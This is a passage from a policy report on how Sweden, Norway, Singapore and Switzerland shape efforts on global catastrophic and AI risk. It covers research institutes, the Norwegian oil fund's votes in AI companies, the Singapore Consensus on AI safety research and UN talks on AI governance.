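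In 1964 Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, suggested founding an institute to commemorate 150 years of Swedish peace. A commission led by Alva Myrdal, a politician and disarmament negotiator, worked out the plan and, according to the institute's own account, recommended a focus on armaments and arms control. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) opened in July 1966 and is best known for its databases on military spending, the arms trade and nuclear weapons.

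The institute costs Sweden little. Parliament's core grant has been 28.4 million kronor a year since 2018, or about $3 million, and inflation has cut its value by roughly a fifth. The amount Norway had promised the vaccine coalition CEPI by 2019 would cover this grant for more than sixty years. According to SIPRI's *Annual Report for 2023* (2023), the institute had an average of 82 employees of 33 nationalities, including 52 researchers. Its total income was 112.9 million kronor. The core grant's share of total income fell from about a third in 2019 to a quarter in 2023, as SIPRI won more project money from Swedish agencies, other governments, the EU and private foundations.

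Other Swedish funding has been less dependable. In 2023 the foreign ministry cut a separate grant from 32.5 million to 20 million kronor and did not settle the amount until 31 July, which contributed to a deficit of 4.6 million. In 2025 the government gave SIPRI an extra 14 million. The Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Government to increase support to peace and security research* (2025) lists its subjects as disinformation, migration, and climate and security, with particular attention to regions of interest to Sweden. None of this money was for research on nuclear weapons, the institute's most obvious link to existential risk.

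SIPRI's *Annual Review 2025* (2026) reports that more than 79,000 news articles mentioned the institute in 2025, and that more than 8,520 outlets covered its yearbook and nuclear figures in launch week. These numbers measure attention, but showing that someone used the research would require identifying a decision that it changed.

There is some better evidence of SIPRI's influence. The secretariat of the Arms Trade Treaty presented SIPRI's data to member states in 2023, and a UN report on military spending drew extensively on the data in 2025. Governments that distrust each other can argue from the same figures. SIPRI also says that two commitments in a 2023 EU agreement on civilian missions abroad came from its recommendations. This is the most specific claim of influence in its annual report, but so far only SIPRI's word supports it. An outsider could test it by comparing the agreement's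 wording with earlier EU drafts and asking officials whether they had already planned the same commitments.

Some of the data would exist without Sweden. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London also publishes figures on armed forces and military budgets, though it charges for them. SIPRI's nuclear estimates are largely the work of Hans Kristensen, a Dane, and Matt Korda, both of the Federation of American Scientists in Washington. SIPRI mainly contributes a respected name and a large audience to those estimates. Its reputation owed something to Swedish neutrality, which ended when Sweden joined NATO in 2024. Foreign journalists and officials still rely on SIPRI, so its record of accuracy may now matter more than neutrality.

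### Planetary boundaries

The nine planetary boundaries are the best-known idea from a Swedish institute. Johan Rockström, who directed the Stockholm Resilience Centre, proposed them in 2009 with 28 other scientists, including Crutzen. The centre is part of Stockholm University and opened in 2007 with long-term money from Mistra, a Swedish foundation for environmental research.

The climate has been unusually stable for the last 11,700 years, the period in which people developed farming and cities. Rockström and his colleagues identified nine processes that help keep the planet in that state, such as the climate, the nitrogen cycle and the ozone layer. For most of them they set a measurable limit, or boundary, at the cautious end of the range in which they thought serious disruption might begin. For carbon dioxide, the range is 350 to 450 parts per million, so the boundary is 350. The atmosphere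 passed that level in the late 1980s and is now at about 425. For ozone, the boundary is a loss of 5 per cent from the pre-industrial level, and the world as a whole is within it, thanks to the Montreal Protocol.

Scientists counted three boundaries as crossed in the first version and seven in a 2025 update. Part of the increase reflects real damage, but they have also quantified boundaries they could not measure in 2009 and redefined others.

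Critics object that most of the nine processes have no known global tipping point. The Breakthrough Institute, an American research group, argued in 2012 that overuse of fresh water or fertiliser causes regional harm, so a single world limit is a poor guide to what any country should do. In 2018 the ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm found no evidence of such a threshold for biodiversity and warned that people might think any damage short of a boundary was harmless. Rockström and his colleagues replied that a boundary is a precautionary limit, placed before the point where a threshold might lie. This answers the charge that they had invented tipping points, but it makes the exact position of each boundary a judgement about acceptable risk. The framework also does not estimate how likely a global collapse is once a boundary has been crossed.

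Many more people cite the planetary boundaries framework than use it. The EU's environmental programme aims for people to live well within planetary boundaries by 2050, but the EU's binding climate targets come from the Paris Agreement and separate scientific advice. At the UN's Rio conference in 2012, governments left the term "planetary boundaries" out of the final declaration, partly because some developing countries feared it would be used to limit their growth. Even sympathetic readers can be careless with the framework. *A system under stress* (Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape, 2026) states that the world has crossed seven of nine "safe and just" boundaries, which seems to combine the nine planetary boundaries with a separate set of eight that also accounts for justice.

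Rockström left Sweden in 2018 to lead a climate institute in Potsdam, which now publishes the yearly count of crossed planetary boundaries. Sweden paid for much of the early work, but part of the project moved to Germany with him.

### A foundation and its prize

Mineur and her co-authors work for the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm. László Szombatfalvy, a Hungarian refugee who made a fortune on the Swedish stock market, founded it in 2012 with about 500 million kronor. If that sum earned 4 per cent a year, the foundation could spend 20 million kronor annually without reducing its capital, which is less than parliament's core grant to SIPRI.

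Its most ambitious project was the New Shape Prize, which offered up to $5 million for better ways to govern global risks. The prize drew more than 2,700 entries from 122 countries. In May 2018, three winners shared $1.8 million. One proposed thoroughly reforming the UN, another proposed that the UN work more through partnerships and gradually hand over its tasks, and the third proposed a system of public deliberation supported by AI.

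No government has adopted any of the three. The first winning team, led by the economist Augusto Lopez-Claros, turned its entry into a book and set up the Global Governance Forum, which the foundation still supports in its efforts to reform the UN Charter. Article 109 allows a conference to review the charter, and no permanent member of the Security Council can veto holding one. But changes take effect only if all five permanent members ratify them, so any one of them can still block the reforms.

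The foundation's choice of subjects has also narrowed. In 2015 it published a list of twelve risks to civilisation, written with the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which included artificial intelligence in general and synthetic biology. *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (Orback, 2026) introduces five: climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and asteroids. The 2026 list leaves out the loss of control of general-purpose AI, which worries many researchers. The focus on military AI suits the foundation's interest in international law, since governments are already discussing rules for it.

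### The researchers who left

Two of the best-known people in existential risk research grew up in Sweden but built their institutes abroad. Nick Bostrom, from Helsingborg, studied in Gothenburg and Stockholm and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Max Tegmark, from Stockholm, became a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and in 2014 co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an American charity that campaigns on the risks of AI.

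Sweden's free universities helped to educate Bostrom and Tegmark, but both men built their institutes in Britain and the United States, where the money and the colleagues were. James Martin, a British computer entrepreneur, funded Bostrom's institute at the start, and American donors later gave it much more. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave Tegmark's Future of Life Institute assets then worth about $665 million, more than fifty times SIPRI's annual income. No Swedish source has offered anything comparable for this field.

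The Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm comes closest to a Swedish equivalent. It began in 1973 as a government secretariat, after another inquiry led by Alva Myrdal, and is now an independent foundation. Its philosophers, among them Gustaf Arrhenius, study what people owe to future generations and how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Philosophers respect this research, but it is hard to name a law or treaty that depended on it.

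Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in April 2024, after years of conflict with the philosophy faculty, which had stopped it from hiring and raising money. Anders Sandberg, a Swede who had worked there for most of its existence, then joined a new centre for long-term research at the Institute for Futures Studies. Great universities abroad do not always support such work, and a small country can gain researchers when one stops.

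In most of these cases, individuals mattered more than location. Myrdal led the inquiries behind two of the institutes, Szombatfalvy's fortune and interests led to a third, and some of the work on planetary boundaries moved to Potsdam with Rockström. Money mattered most for SIPRI. Its data are valuable because it has collected them in the same way for decades, and few private donors would have paid for that. The amount needed was not large. At SIPRI's average staff cost of about 860,000 kronor, a second grant the size of its core grant would pay for about 33 people, enough for a serious institute on almost any existential risk.

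## Norway's oil fund as a shareholder in AI companies

Sweden's institutes each work with a few million dollars a year. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the oil fund, held 22,014 billion kroner, or about $2.35 trillion, on 30 September 2026, according to Habertürk's *Norveç Varlık Fonu 30 milyar dolar kaybetti* (2026). That is about $420,000 for each person in Norway. The fund owns shares in most of the listed companies that build frontier AI or design its chips, so Norway has votes in firms it has little power to regulate. The fund has voted cautiously, and the size of its American investments has made Norway more careful about offending the United States.

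### What the fund owns

Norway began paying oil and gas revenue into the fund in 1996 and invests all of it abroad to avoid overheating the economy at home. Parliament passes the fund's governing law, the finance ministry sets its mandate, and Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), a branch of the central bank, runs it. NBIM's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026) states that the fund's objective is the highest possible return after costs at an acceptable level of risk. The fund must also invest responsibly, but only within that objective.

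About 72 per cent of the fund's money is in shares of some 7,100 companies. On average, the fund owns 1.5 per cent of every listed company in the world. It holds a lot of Nvidia because it follows an index closely and Nvidia is large, whether or not its managers think AI is a good investment.

The table shows five of the fund's holdings on 30 June 2026. The krone values come from Norges Bank Investment Management's *Press conference 12 August* (2026), and most of the ownership figures come from The Business Times' *Norway wealth fund posts record US$184 billion profit in first half* (2026). The dollar value and percentages for Amazon are estimates based on the krone value and the company's share count.

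| Company | Billion kroner | US$ billion | Share of company | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 612 | 62 | 1.28% | 1.28% |
| Alphabet | 499 | 50 | 1.17% | 0.52% |
| Microsoft | 347 | 35 | 1.27% | 1.27% |
| Amazon | 315 | 32 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Meta | 169 | 17 | 1.19% | 0.54% |

Together these stakes were worth about $196 billion, or 8.6 per cent of the fund. The voting figures for Alphabet and Meta come from Universal Asset Owners' *The Allocation Nobody Made* (2026), a newsletter for large investors. They are lower than the ownership figures because the founders of both companies hold special shares with ten votes each.

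The fund generally cannot buy shares in unlisted companies, and parliament left that rule in place in the spring of 2026. The main exception is for a company whose board has said it intends to list. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private in the summer of 2026, when the fund last published its full holdings. The fund has an indirect interest in them through its shares in Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, which have invested in one or both, but this gives it no vote at either company.

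If the two laboratories go public, the fund will probably own part of them within weeks. SpaceX, which had acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI, went public on 12 June 2026 and entered the fund's index ten days later. By the end of the month, the fund held $1.2 billion of SpaceX's shares. It also held $552 million of the company's bonds, which it did not need to buy to track a share index.

### What it asks of AI companies

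The fund's mildest tool is to publish what it expects from companies, as it did for AI in August 2023. Its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, was enthusiastic about the technology and said that firms which ignored it would show themselves to be "complete morons", according to The Star's *Norway wealth fund to firms* (2023).

In the fund's statement *Responsible artificial intelligence*, Tangen and Ihenacho hold boards accountable for how their companies develop and use AI. They say a company should be able to explain how it designed, trained and tested a system, and should give auditors or regulators enough information to check. Systems that could pose particularly severe risks need extra controls and regular independent audits. Tangen and Ihenacho also support comprehensive regulation and mention that many experts and companies favour an international oversight body.

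AI safety researchers ask for much of this. But the statement does not define a severe risk or specify when a company should stop training a model or decline to release it. A board could therefore claim to meet the fund's expectations without changing anything.

The fund also tries to influence companies by talking to them. Its staff held 2,058 meetings with companies in the first half of 2026 and raised governance or sustainability at 43 per cent of them. They asked most often about capital management, climate change and staff, so AI does not seem to have been a leading subject. However, Carine Smith Ihenacho, the fund's governance chief, said in 2024 that boards generally needed to know more about AI (Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway’s wealth fund says* (2024)). Tangen can also reach people whom few ministers from small countries could. For example,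 OpenAI's Sam Altman has been a guest on his podcast. But private conversations leave little evidence, and it is hard to find an AI developer that credits the fund with changing its safety practices.

### Votes and proposals

The fund votes at nearly all of its companies' shareholder meetings and publishes its voting intentions five days before each meeting, so other investors can follow its lead. It supports the board by default and tries to avoid micromanaging. In the first half of 2025 it voted as the board recommended on 95 per cent of resolutions, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Our voting first half 2025* (2025).

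The fund has backed some shareholder proposals concerning AI. In early 2024 it supported an American union federation's proposal that Apple report on its use of AI and publish any ethical guidelines it had. The proposal won a little over a third of the votes. In December 2025 the fund supported a proposal that Microsoft report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems, which bears on where the company sells cloud computing and AI. It also opposed the re-election of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as chair of the board. It lost both Microsoft votes. The Apple and Microsoft proposals asked only for reports and would not have limited what the companies could build.

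Proposals of this kind are becoming rarer. The fund backed 73 sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 160 the year before (IPE, 2026). Norges Bank Investment Management's *First half 2026* (2026) reports that the number of such proposals fell by another half and warns that shareholders' rights are weakening worldwide.

The fund could also file its own proposals. It filed climate proposals at a few American companies in 2023 but has since retreated, according to IPE's *NBIM backs away from filing shareholder requests, according to AGM data*. Filing has also become harder, because the American securities regulator announced that it would not review companies' decisions to leave proposals off the ballot in 2026. Amazon then left a proposal on workers' freedom of association off its ballot, according to *Responsible Investments Report 2025* (2026), published by one of the investors behind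 the proposal. A company could exclude a proposal on AI safety in the same way.

### What one per cent can do

Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61 per cent of Meta's votes, so the fund cannot pass a shareholder proposal that he opposes. If the fund proposed that Meta let outside experts test every new model before release, and Zuckerberg voted against it, the proposal could win at most about 39 per cent of the vote. That would require the support of every other shareholder, including the fund with its 0.54 per cent.

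The fund could aim instead for a majority of the votes that Zuckerberg does not control. This would take just under 20 per cent of all votes, and the fund would supply about one in 36 of the votes needed. Such a result would embarrass Meta and might encourage a regulator to act. But Zuckerberg could ignore it, and the other shareholders could not replace the directors without his votes.

Nobody controls Microsoft in this way, so a proposal there could pass. If every shareholder voted, passing it would take 40 investors with stakes as large as Norway's. The outcome depends much more on Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street than on Norway. These three American fund managers together hold about a fifth of Microsoft and usually side with boards. Even a majority vote would probably not bind the company, because most American shareholder proposals are advisory.

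The fund has 0.01 per cent of the votes at SpaceX and Musk has more than 80 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Norway’s wealth fund holds US$1.2 billion stake in SpaceX* (2026). Musk has a much smaller share of the votes at Tesla, but the fund has had no more success there. In November 2025 it opposed a pay package for him worth up to about a trillion dollars, but more than three-quarters of the votes were in favour.

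Norway's oil fund is large enough to get a meeting, put a question on the record and strengthen a campaign that already has wide support, but it cannot make a developer delay a model. Its support for regulation may have more effect than its votes, since a law would also bind Zuckerberg and Musk.

### Whether selling changes a company

The fund's last resort is to sell its shares in a company. Under guidelines from 2004, an independent Council on Ethics investigates companies and recommends which to exclude. The central bank's board decides, and has usually followed the council's advice. The fund also excludes whole categories of companies, including makers of tobacco, cluster munitions and key parts of nuclear weapons and, since 2016, companies that depend heavily on coal.

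There is little evidence that these sales do much beyond changing who owns the shares. When the fund sells, another investor buys, and the company loses no money. A lasting fall in the share price would make it more expensive for the company to raise new capital, but the price would stay down only if a large proportion of investors avoided the shares. The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated that ethical divestment had raised the cost of capital for affected American companies by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The effect may be larger for coal companies, because many banks and insurers have also stopped dealing with them.

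Even when an excluded company changes, the fund may not be the reason. The fund excluded the mining company Rio Tinto in 2008 over the Grasberg mine in Indonesia, which discharges its waste into a river. It readmitted Rio Tinto in 2019, after the company sold its interest to an Indonesian state firm, but the mine carried on as before. Textron, an American manufacturer that the fund excluded in 2009 for making cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016. It blamed the difficulty of getting political approval for foreign sales, which owed more to Congress, and perhaps to the stigma created by the cluster munitions treaty, than to the fund.

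Exclusion is easier to defend as a way to inform other investors. After each sale, the council published its full reasoning, often based on years of investigation, and other investors used it. Some companies also changed their practices while the council was still investigating them. This suggests that the threat of public exclusion influences companies more than the sale itself. After selling, the fund has no votes and much less reason to expect an answer from the company.

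### The pause on ethical exclusions

In August 2025 the fund excluded five Israeli banks and the American manufacturer Caterpillar, whose bulldozers Israel had used in Gaza and the West Bank. The US State Department protested. Leading Republicans called for visa restrictions on the fund's managers and for tariffs on Norway above the existing 15 per cent, according to Investor.bg, a Bulgarian financial site that cited Bloomberg.

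The same reasoning could apply to much larger holdings. In July a UN human rights expert had accused Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, among others, of involvement in Israel's treatment of the Palestinians. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, told parliament in November that the guidelines could force the fund to sell these three companies (ECO's *Noruega relaxa regras de investimento do fundo soberano* (2025)). He said that the seven most valuable companies in the world made up 16 per cent of the fund's shares, and that without them it would no longer be a broad global index fund.

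Parliament voted that day to suspend the council's recommendations for exclusion while a committee reviewed the rules. The Labour government passed the measure with Conservative votes, against three parties it normally relies on. Stoltenberg denied that foreign pressure was behind the vote. Ingrid Fiskaa of the Socialist Left said the reason was undoubtedly fear of how President Trump would react, according to HotNews.ro's *Mutare șoc a Norvegiei, care suspendă regulile de investiții etice*. The timing supports her, since even the Conservatives questioned the haste. But the fund would have had trouble selling such a large part of its portfolio under any American president.

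During the pause, the council has sent its findings to the fund's managers, who can raise them with the company or consider them when voting. By mid-October 2026, the managers had not sold any holdings on the council's advice, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*.

The committee, led by the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, reported that month. It proposed keeping the ban on makers of nuclear weapons but exempting companies based in allied nuclear states, such as Boeing, Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems. It also proposed dropping the requirement to assess whether armies use a company's weapons lawfully. It warned that other governments increasingly see selling shares on ethical grounds as a political act and may retaliate against Norway (Realtid's *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring*).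 The Norwegian Red Cross called investment in nuclear weapons makers a serious ethical departure. Such investment would also be odd for Norway, which hosted the first conference on the humanitarian effects of those weapons. Parliament will probably vote in mid-2027, and the temporary rules apply until then.

### Returns against influence

More than half of the fund's assets are in the United States, and the fund pays for a quarter of Norway's public spending. The United States could hurt Norway through those assets far more easily than Norway could use them to change an American company, so great wealth can discourage a small country from speaking out.

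The fund also depends on the success of AI. In its own stress test, it lost more than a third of its value when AI shares collapsed and the wider market then fell. Tangen warned in August 2026 that the fund could disappear. This exposure gives the fund a reason not to demand measures that would slow the industry down.

But an investor with shares across the whole market also has a financial reason to want safe AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could gain $10 billion in value by skipping a safety measure, and that this adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that destroys 30 per cent of the value of the world's shares. With a 1.2 per cent stake in the developer, the fund would gain $120 million. But it has about $1.65 trillion in shares, so its expected loss would be about $495 million. The fund should therefore oppose the developer's decision on financial grounds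 alone.

*Universal Asset Owners* makes the related point that a fund too large to sell its holdings has to influence the companies it owns. But nobody can show whether the company's decision adds a risk of one in a thousand or one in a million, and at one in a million the fund should welcome the decision. The next half-year report would include the gain but not the risk, so managers whom parliament judges on returns will tend to give the company the benefit of the doubt.

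### The oil exporter's reputation

Critics of Norway's climate policy say that a country living off oil and gas should not lecture others about global dangers. Norway pays to protect rainforests, and its fund asks companies to reach net zero emissions by 2050, but Norway's oil and gas exports release roughly ten times as much carbon dioxide as the country emits at home. The state paid another 94 billion kroner into the fund in the first half of 2026. The Norwegian campaign group Future in Our Hands examined 23 important votes at 12 oil and gas producers in 2025 and concluded that the fund had done too little to hold their boards to account, according to ESG News' *Norway Wealth Fund Faces NGO Scrutiny Over Climate Voting Record*.

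Other countries would replace only part of any oil that Norway left in the ground, because a smaller supply raises the price and people then use somewhat less. This weakens the defence that they would replace all of it. Researchers at Statistics Norway calculated in 2017 that if Norway wanted to cut global emissions by a given amount at the lowest cost, about two-thirds of the cut should come from producing less oil. A better reply from Norway's defenders is that the rainforest money does the same good wherever it came from, and that a country can be right about a danger from which it profits.

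The same charge could apply to AI. Norway's government has modelled its AI principles on its oil policy. In September 2026 it joined Finland in calling for control of frontier AI, while its fund owned large stakes in the industry. These stakes may make the call more credible, since Norway would bear part of the cost of controls. If controls cut the value of the five companies in the table by a tenth, the fund would lose about $20 billion, or $3,500 for each Norwegian. Other governments would have more reason to believe that Norway accepts this cost if its fund voted for stricter controls at the companies.

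## Singapore and Switzerland as hosts and brokers on AI

Norway's oil fund gives it votes in AI companies but hardly any say over what they build. Singapore and Switzerland have taken the much cheaper approach of bringing together the people who might agree on limits. In April 2025 Singapore got researchers from rival American and Chinese institutions to agree on common priorities for AI safety research, and in September 2026 it suggested a UN treaty on AI. Geneva hosted the first UN dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, and Switzerland will hold the next large AI summit there in June 2027. Neither the United States nor China has accepted a binding limit on frontier AI at any such meeting.

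### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss which problems in AI safety most needed research. A committee of eight scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had written a draft. It drew heavily on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs and 33 governments back. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), completed after several rounds of comments, sets out the points on which the participants broadly agreed.

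The contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and public laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai. They took part as individuals, so the text does not bind their employers.

Song and colleagues divide the research into risk assessment, development and control. Risk assessment means measuring what a system can do and how likely it is to cause harm. It includes finding ways for outsiders to audit a model without being able to steal it. Development means specifying how a system should behave, designing it, and verifying that it meets the specification. A system that meets a wrong specification can still be dangerous, so someone also has to test whether the specification serves the people it affects. Control means monitoring a system after its release and intervening when it misbehaves.

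The argument for cooperating is that some safety research gives a competitor little advantage. Boeing and Airbus share information about accidents because a crash hurts the whole industry. Similarly, American and Chinese developers might both gain from agreeing on how much help with cyberattacks a model may give before it counts as too dangerous. Song and colleagues call technical work necessary but not sufficient for safety, yet they left AI policy out. Leaving it out made agreement much easier, since researchers can agree that a problem deserves study without agreeing on who should stop building what.

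A second meeting followed in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, whereas the 2025 list had nobody from a large Chinese technology company. No contributor on either list is shown with an American federal agency as their affiliation.

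Bengio and colleagues added societal resilience as a fourth area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also wrote a companion report on AI agents, which act on their own as well as answer questions. Its ten principles include giving an agent no more access than its task requires and making sure people can interrupt it.

The Consensus also acknowledges that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will achieve little without stronger incentives and accountability. This limits what a research agenda can do. The best evidence of an effect would be a funder or laboratory that changed its plans because of the Consensus, but so far the clearest change is in who attends the meetings.

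Some of this contact would have happened without Singapore. Bengio, Russell and several leading Chinese scientists had been meeting since 2023 in a private series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Singapore added a government sponsor, more company staff, and officials from the institutes that test models for governments.

### Joint tests and the Forum of Small States

Singapore has had an AI safety institute since 2024, at Nanyang Technological University. It belongs to an international network whose members jointly test the same models to see whether their methods give comparable results. In one exercise, Singapore and Japan led tests of two openly available models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Swahili. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. The testers also found that they could not rely on an AI model to grade the answers without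 human checks. In a later exercise on agents, Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of private data, and Britain led those for cyberattacks.

Language testing suits a small multilingual country, and larger institutes had neglected it. It also matters for misuse, because someone who cannot get dangerous instructions in English may try another language. But Singapore's institute cannot make an American or Chinese company hand over a model before release. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, has argued that smaller states need to turn scientific findings into policy and invest in rigorous testing (Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*). Singapore also works on common digital rules with the ten other members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven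 era*).

Singapore's widest network is the Forum of Small States, an informal group it founded at the UN in 1992 for countries with fewer than about ten million people. The group has 108 members, more than half of the UN's 193. They do not vote as a bloc, but they share briefings and contacts, and sometimes one of them gets an important post. In Balakrishnan (2023), *National Statement by Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*, Singapore's foreign minister welcomed the election of Dennis Francis of Trinidad and Tobago, a fellow member state, as president of the General Assembly. In 2024 Singapore and Rwanda published an AI playbook for small states, with advice on skills, rules and safe use.

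The playbook has little to do with catastrophic risk, since most of its readers will buy AI from abroad and never train a frontier model. The forum's votes could matter more. If all 108 members supported a resolution to open treaty talks, they would form a majority of the General Assembly, though not two-thirds. The countries with the leading developers could still ignore any resulting treaty.

### Balakrishnan's case against a halt

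On 26 September 2026 Vivian Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that it was "too late to call for a halt" to frontier AI. He blamed the rivalry between the superpowers and the huge financial incentives of companies that already have frontier models, as Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. The day before, in New York, he had said that China thinks missing the industrial revolution led to more than a century of humiliation, and that it has no intention of missing AI. Singapore's government had taken a similar line at the Security Council a year earlier, saying that AI would be used "whether we like it or not" (Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025)).

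Balakrishnan named three dangers: loss of control over autonomous systems, the use of AI to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and economic and political upheaval. He wanted rigorous tests before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways for people to intervene. He said governments should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He suggested the convention without offering a draft or a date. He also thought the world might need an institution that sets technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union does, and carries out checks, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

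He acknowledged that governments do not trust each other enough for much of this. According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, they could start with scientific cooperation, developing comparable tests and a quick way to report serious incidents across borders. Turkey's president also called for a common legal framework at the same session. Singapore had joined Finland and Norway's call for control of frontier AI that week.

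Balakrishnan's argument against a halt also counts against his proposal. If rivalry and profit stop the United States and China from pausing, the same pressures will make both countries reluctant to accept binding limits in a treaty. The best reply is that a framework convention would require much less at first, so governments could join before they are ready for limits. Singapore also has a financial interest in opposing a halt. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, helped lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026 and could lose a lot of money if a halt happened.

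### How a framework convention works

A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and creates institutions first and leaves most specific limits for later. Governments agree on an objective, definitions and general duties, such as reporting what they do at home. They also set up a regular conference of members, a secretariat and usually a group of scientific advisers. When they are ready for specific limits, they negotiate a protocol, which each government ratifies separately.

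The ozone treaties worked like this. The Vienna Convention came first, and the Montreal Protocol then set the limits. If members cannot all agree to tighten the protocol's limits on a chemical, they can tighten them by a two-thirds vote that also binds those who voted against. The table shows how long three framework conventions took to produce limits on emissions.

| Problem | Convention adopted | First protocol with limits adopted | Limits in force | Years from convention to limits |
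|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid rain in Europe and North America | 1979 | 1985 | 1987 | 8 |
| Ozone depletion | 1985 | 1987 | 1989 | 4 |
| Climate change | 1992 | 1997 | 2005 | 13 |

The main strength of this method is that reluctant powers often accept the first step. Sweden and Norway, whose lakes were damaged by other countries' sulphur, pressed for a treaty on acid rain, and the United States and the Soviet Union joined it during the Cold War. The treaty gave members shared measurements of how far the pollution travelled, which made it harder to deny responsibility.

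But a country can join the convention and then refuse the protocol. Britain and the United States did not join the first protocol limiting sulphur emissions, and the United States ratified the climate convention in 1992 but never the Kyoto Protocol. Members of the climate convention have never agreed on voting rules, so they take most decisions by consensus, which lets a few countries block them. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about two-thirds since 1992. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the climate convention.

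Diplomats negotiated the climate convention in about 15 months. If talks on AI began in January 2027 and went as quickly, they would finish in spring 2028. At the pace of the three earlier treaties, limits would come into force between 2032 and 2041. The early end of that range seems optimistic because DuPont had substitutes to sell when it accepted limits on CFCs, while nobody can yet sell a risk-free substitute that does the same work as a frontier model. AI does resemble the ozone problem in that a few companies in a few countries make the dangerous product.

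The early parts of a convention could be useful much sooner. Governments could report serious incidents to each other and compare test results as soon as they agreed how, even without a treaty. The Council of Europe set a regional precedent in September 2024 when it opened a framework convention on AI for signature, but that convention deals mainly with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and members need not apply it to national security.

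### Good offices and Geneva

Good offices are the help a third state gives to parties in a dispute. The simplest kind is providing a venue. A state can also carry messages, as Switzerland has done between the United States and Iran since 1980, when the two broke off diplomatic relations. A mediator goes further and proposes terms, which requires more trust from both sides.

Geneva's advantage is largely practical. The city hosts the UN's European headquarters, the International Telecommunication Union, the World Health Organization and the Conference on Disarmament. Most governments, including poor ones, already keep diplomats there, so they can attend a meeting at little expense. The Swiss government has approved 269 million francs to strengthen Geneva's international role, according to Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2025).

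### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. The panel has 40 experts from different regions and disciplines (Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*, 2026). They review the evidence for governments, somewhat as the UN's climate panel does. The Dialogue lets governments, companies and campaigners discuss that evidence. Neither can make rules, and both deal only with civilian uses of AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries to vote against.

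Singapore welcomed the Dialogue at its launch because it was open to companies and experts as well as governments (Teo (2025), *Intervention by Minister Josephine Teo at the High-Level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*). The first session opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026 with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in a discussion of AI before, and their participation is the Dialogue's clearest result so far. Safety had to compete with many other subjects. One speaker, in a United Nations transcript of these discussions, asked for the environment to have a clear place on the next agenda.

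The panel has since written a paper on the value of testing models in local languages. Vukosi Marivate, a panel member from the University of Pretoria, said that models do markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. This agrees with what Singapore and its partners found in their joint tests. Testing in local languages is a part of safety testing that countries without AI companies are best placed to do.

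Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, discussed the subject further at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Guterres asked governments to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework would help countries build their own safety institutions and would not be a treaty or a regulation (Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). Gill pointed out that rich countries have 500 computer incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

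Mottley had sharper demands. She wanted an AI company to pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and she wanted the right to switch off any system her government buys. A small state could write the second demand into a purchase contract without waiting for a treaty, though it might struggle to find a seller who accepts it. According to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, the final declaration contained no firm funding, and there was no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

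Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and its income per head is about half of the $50,000 that counts as wealthy in this report. It put AI safety on the agenda without Swiss or Norwegian wealth, though it needed the UN as a partner.

### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

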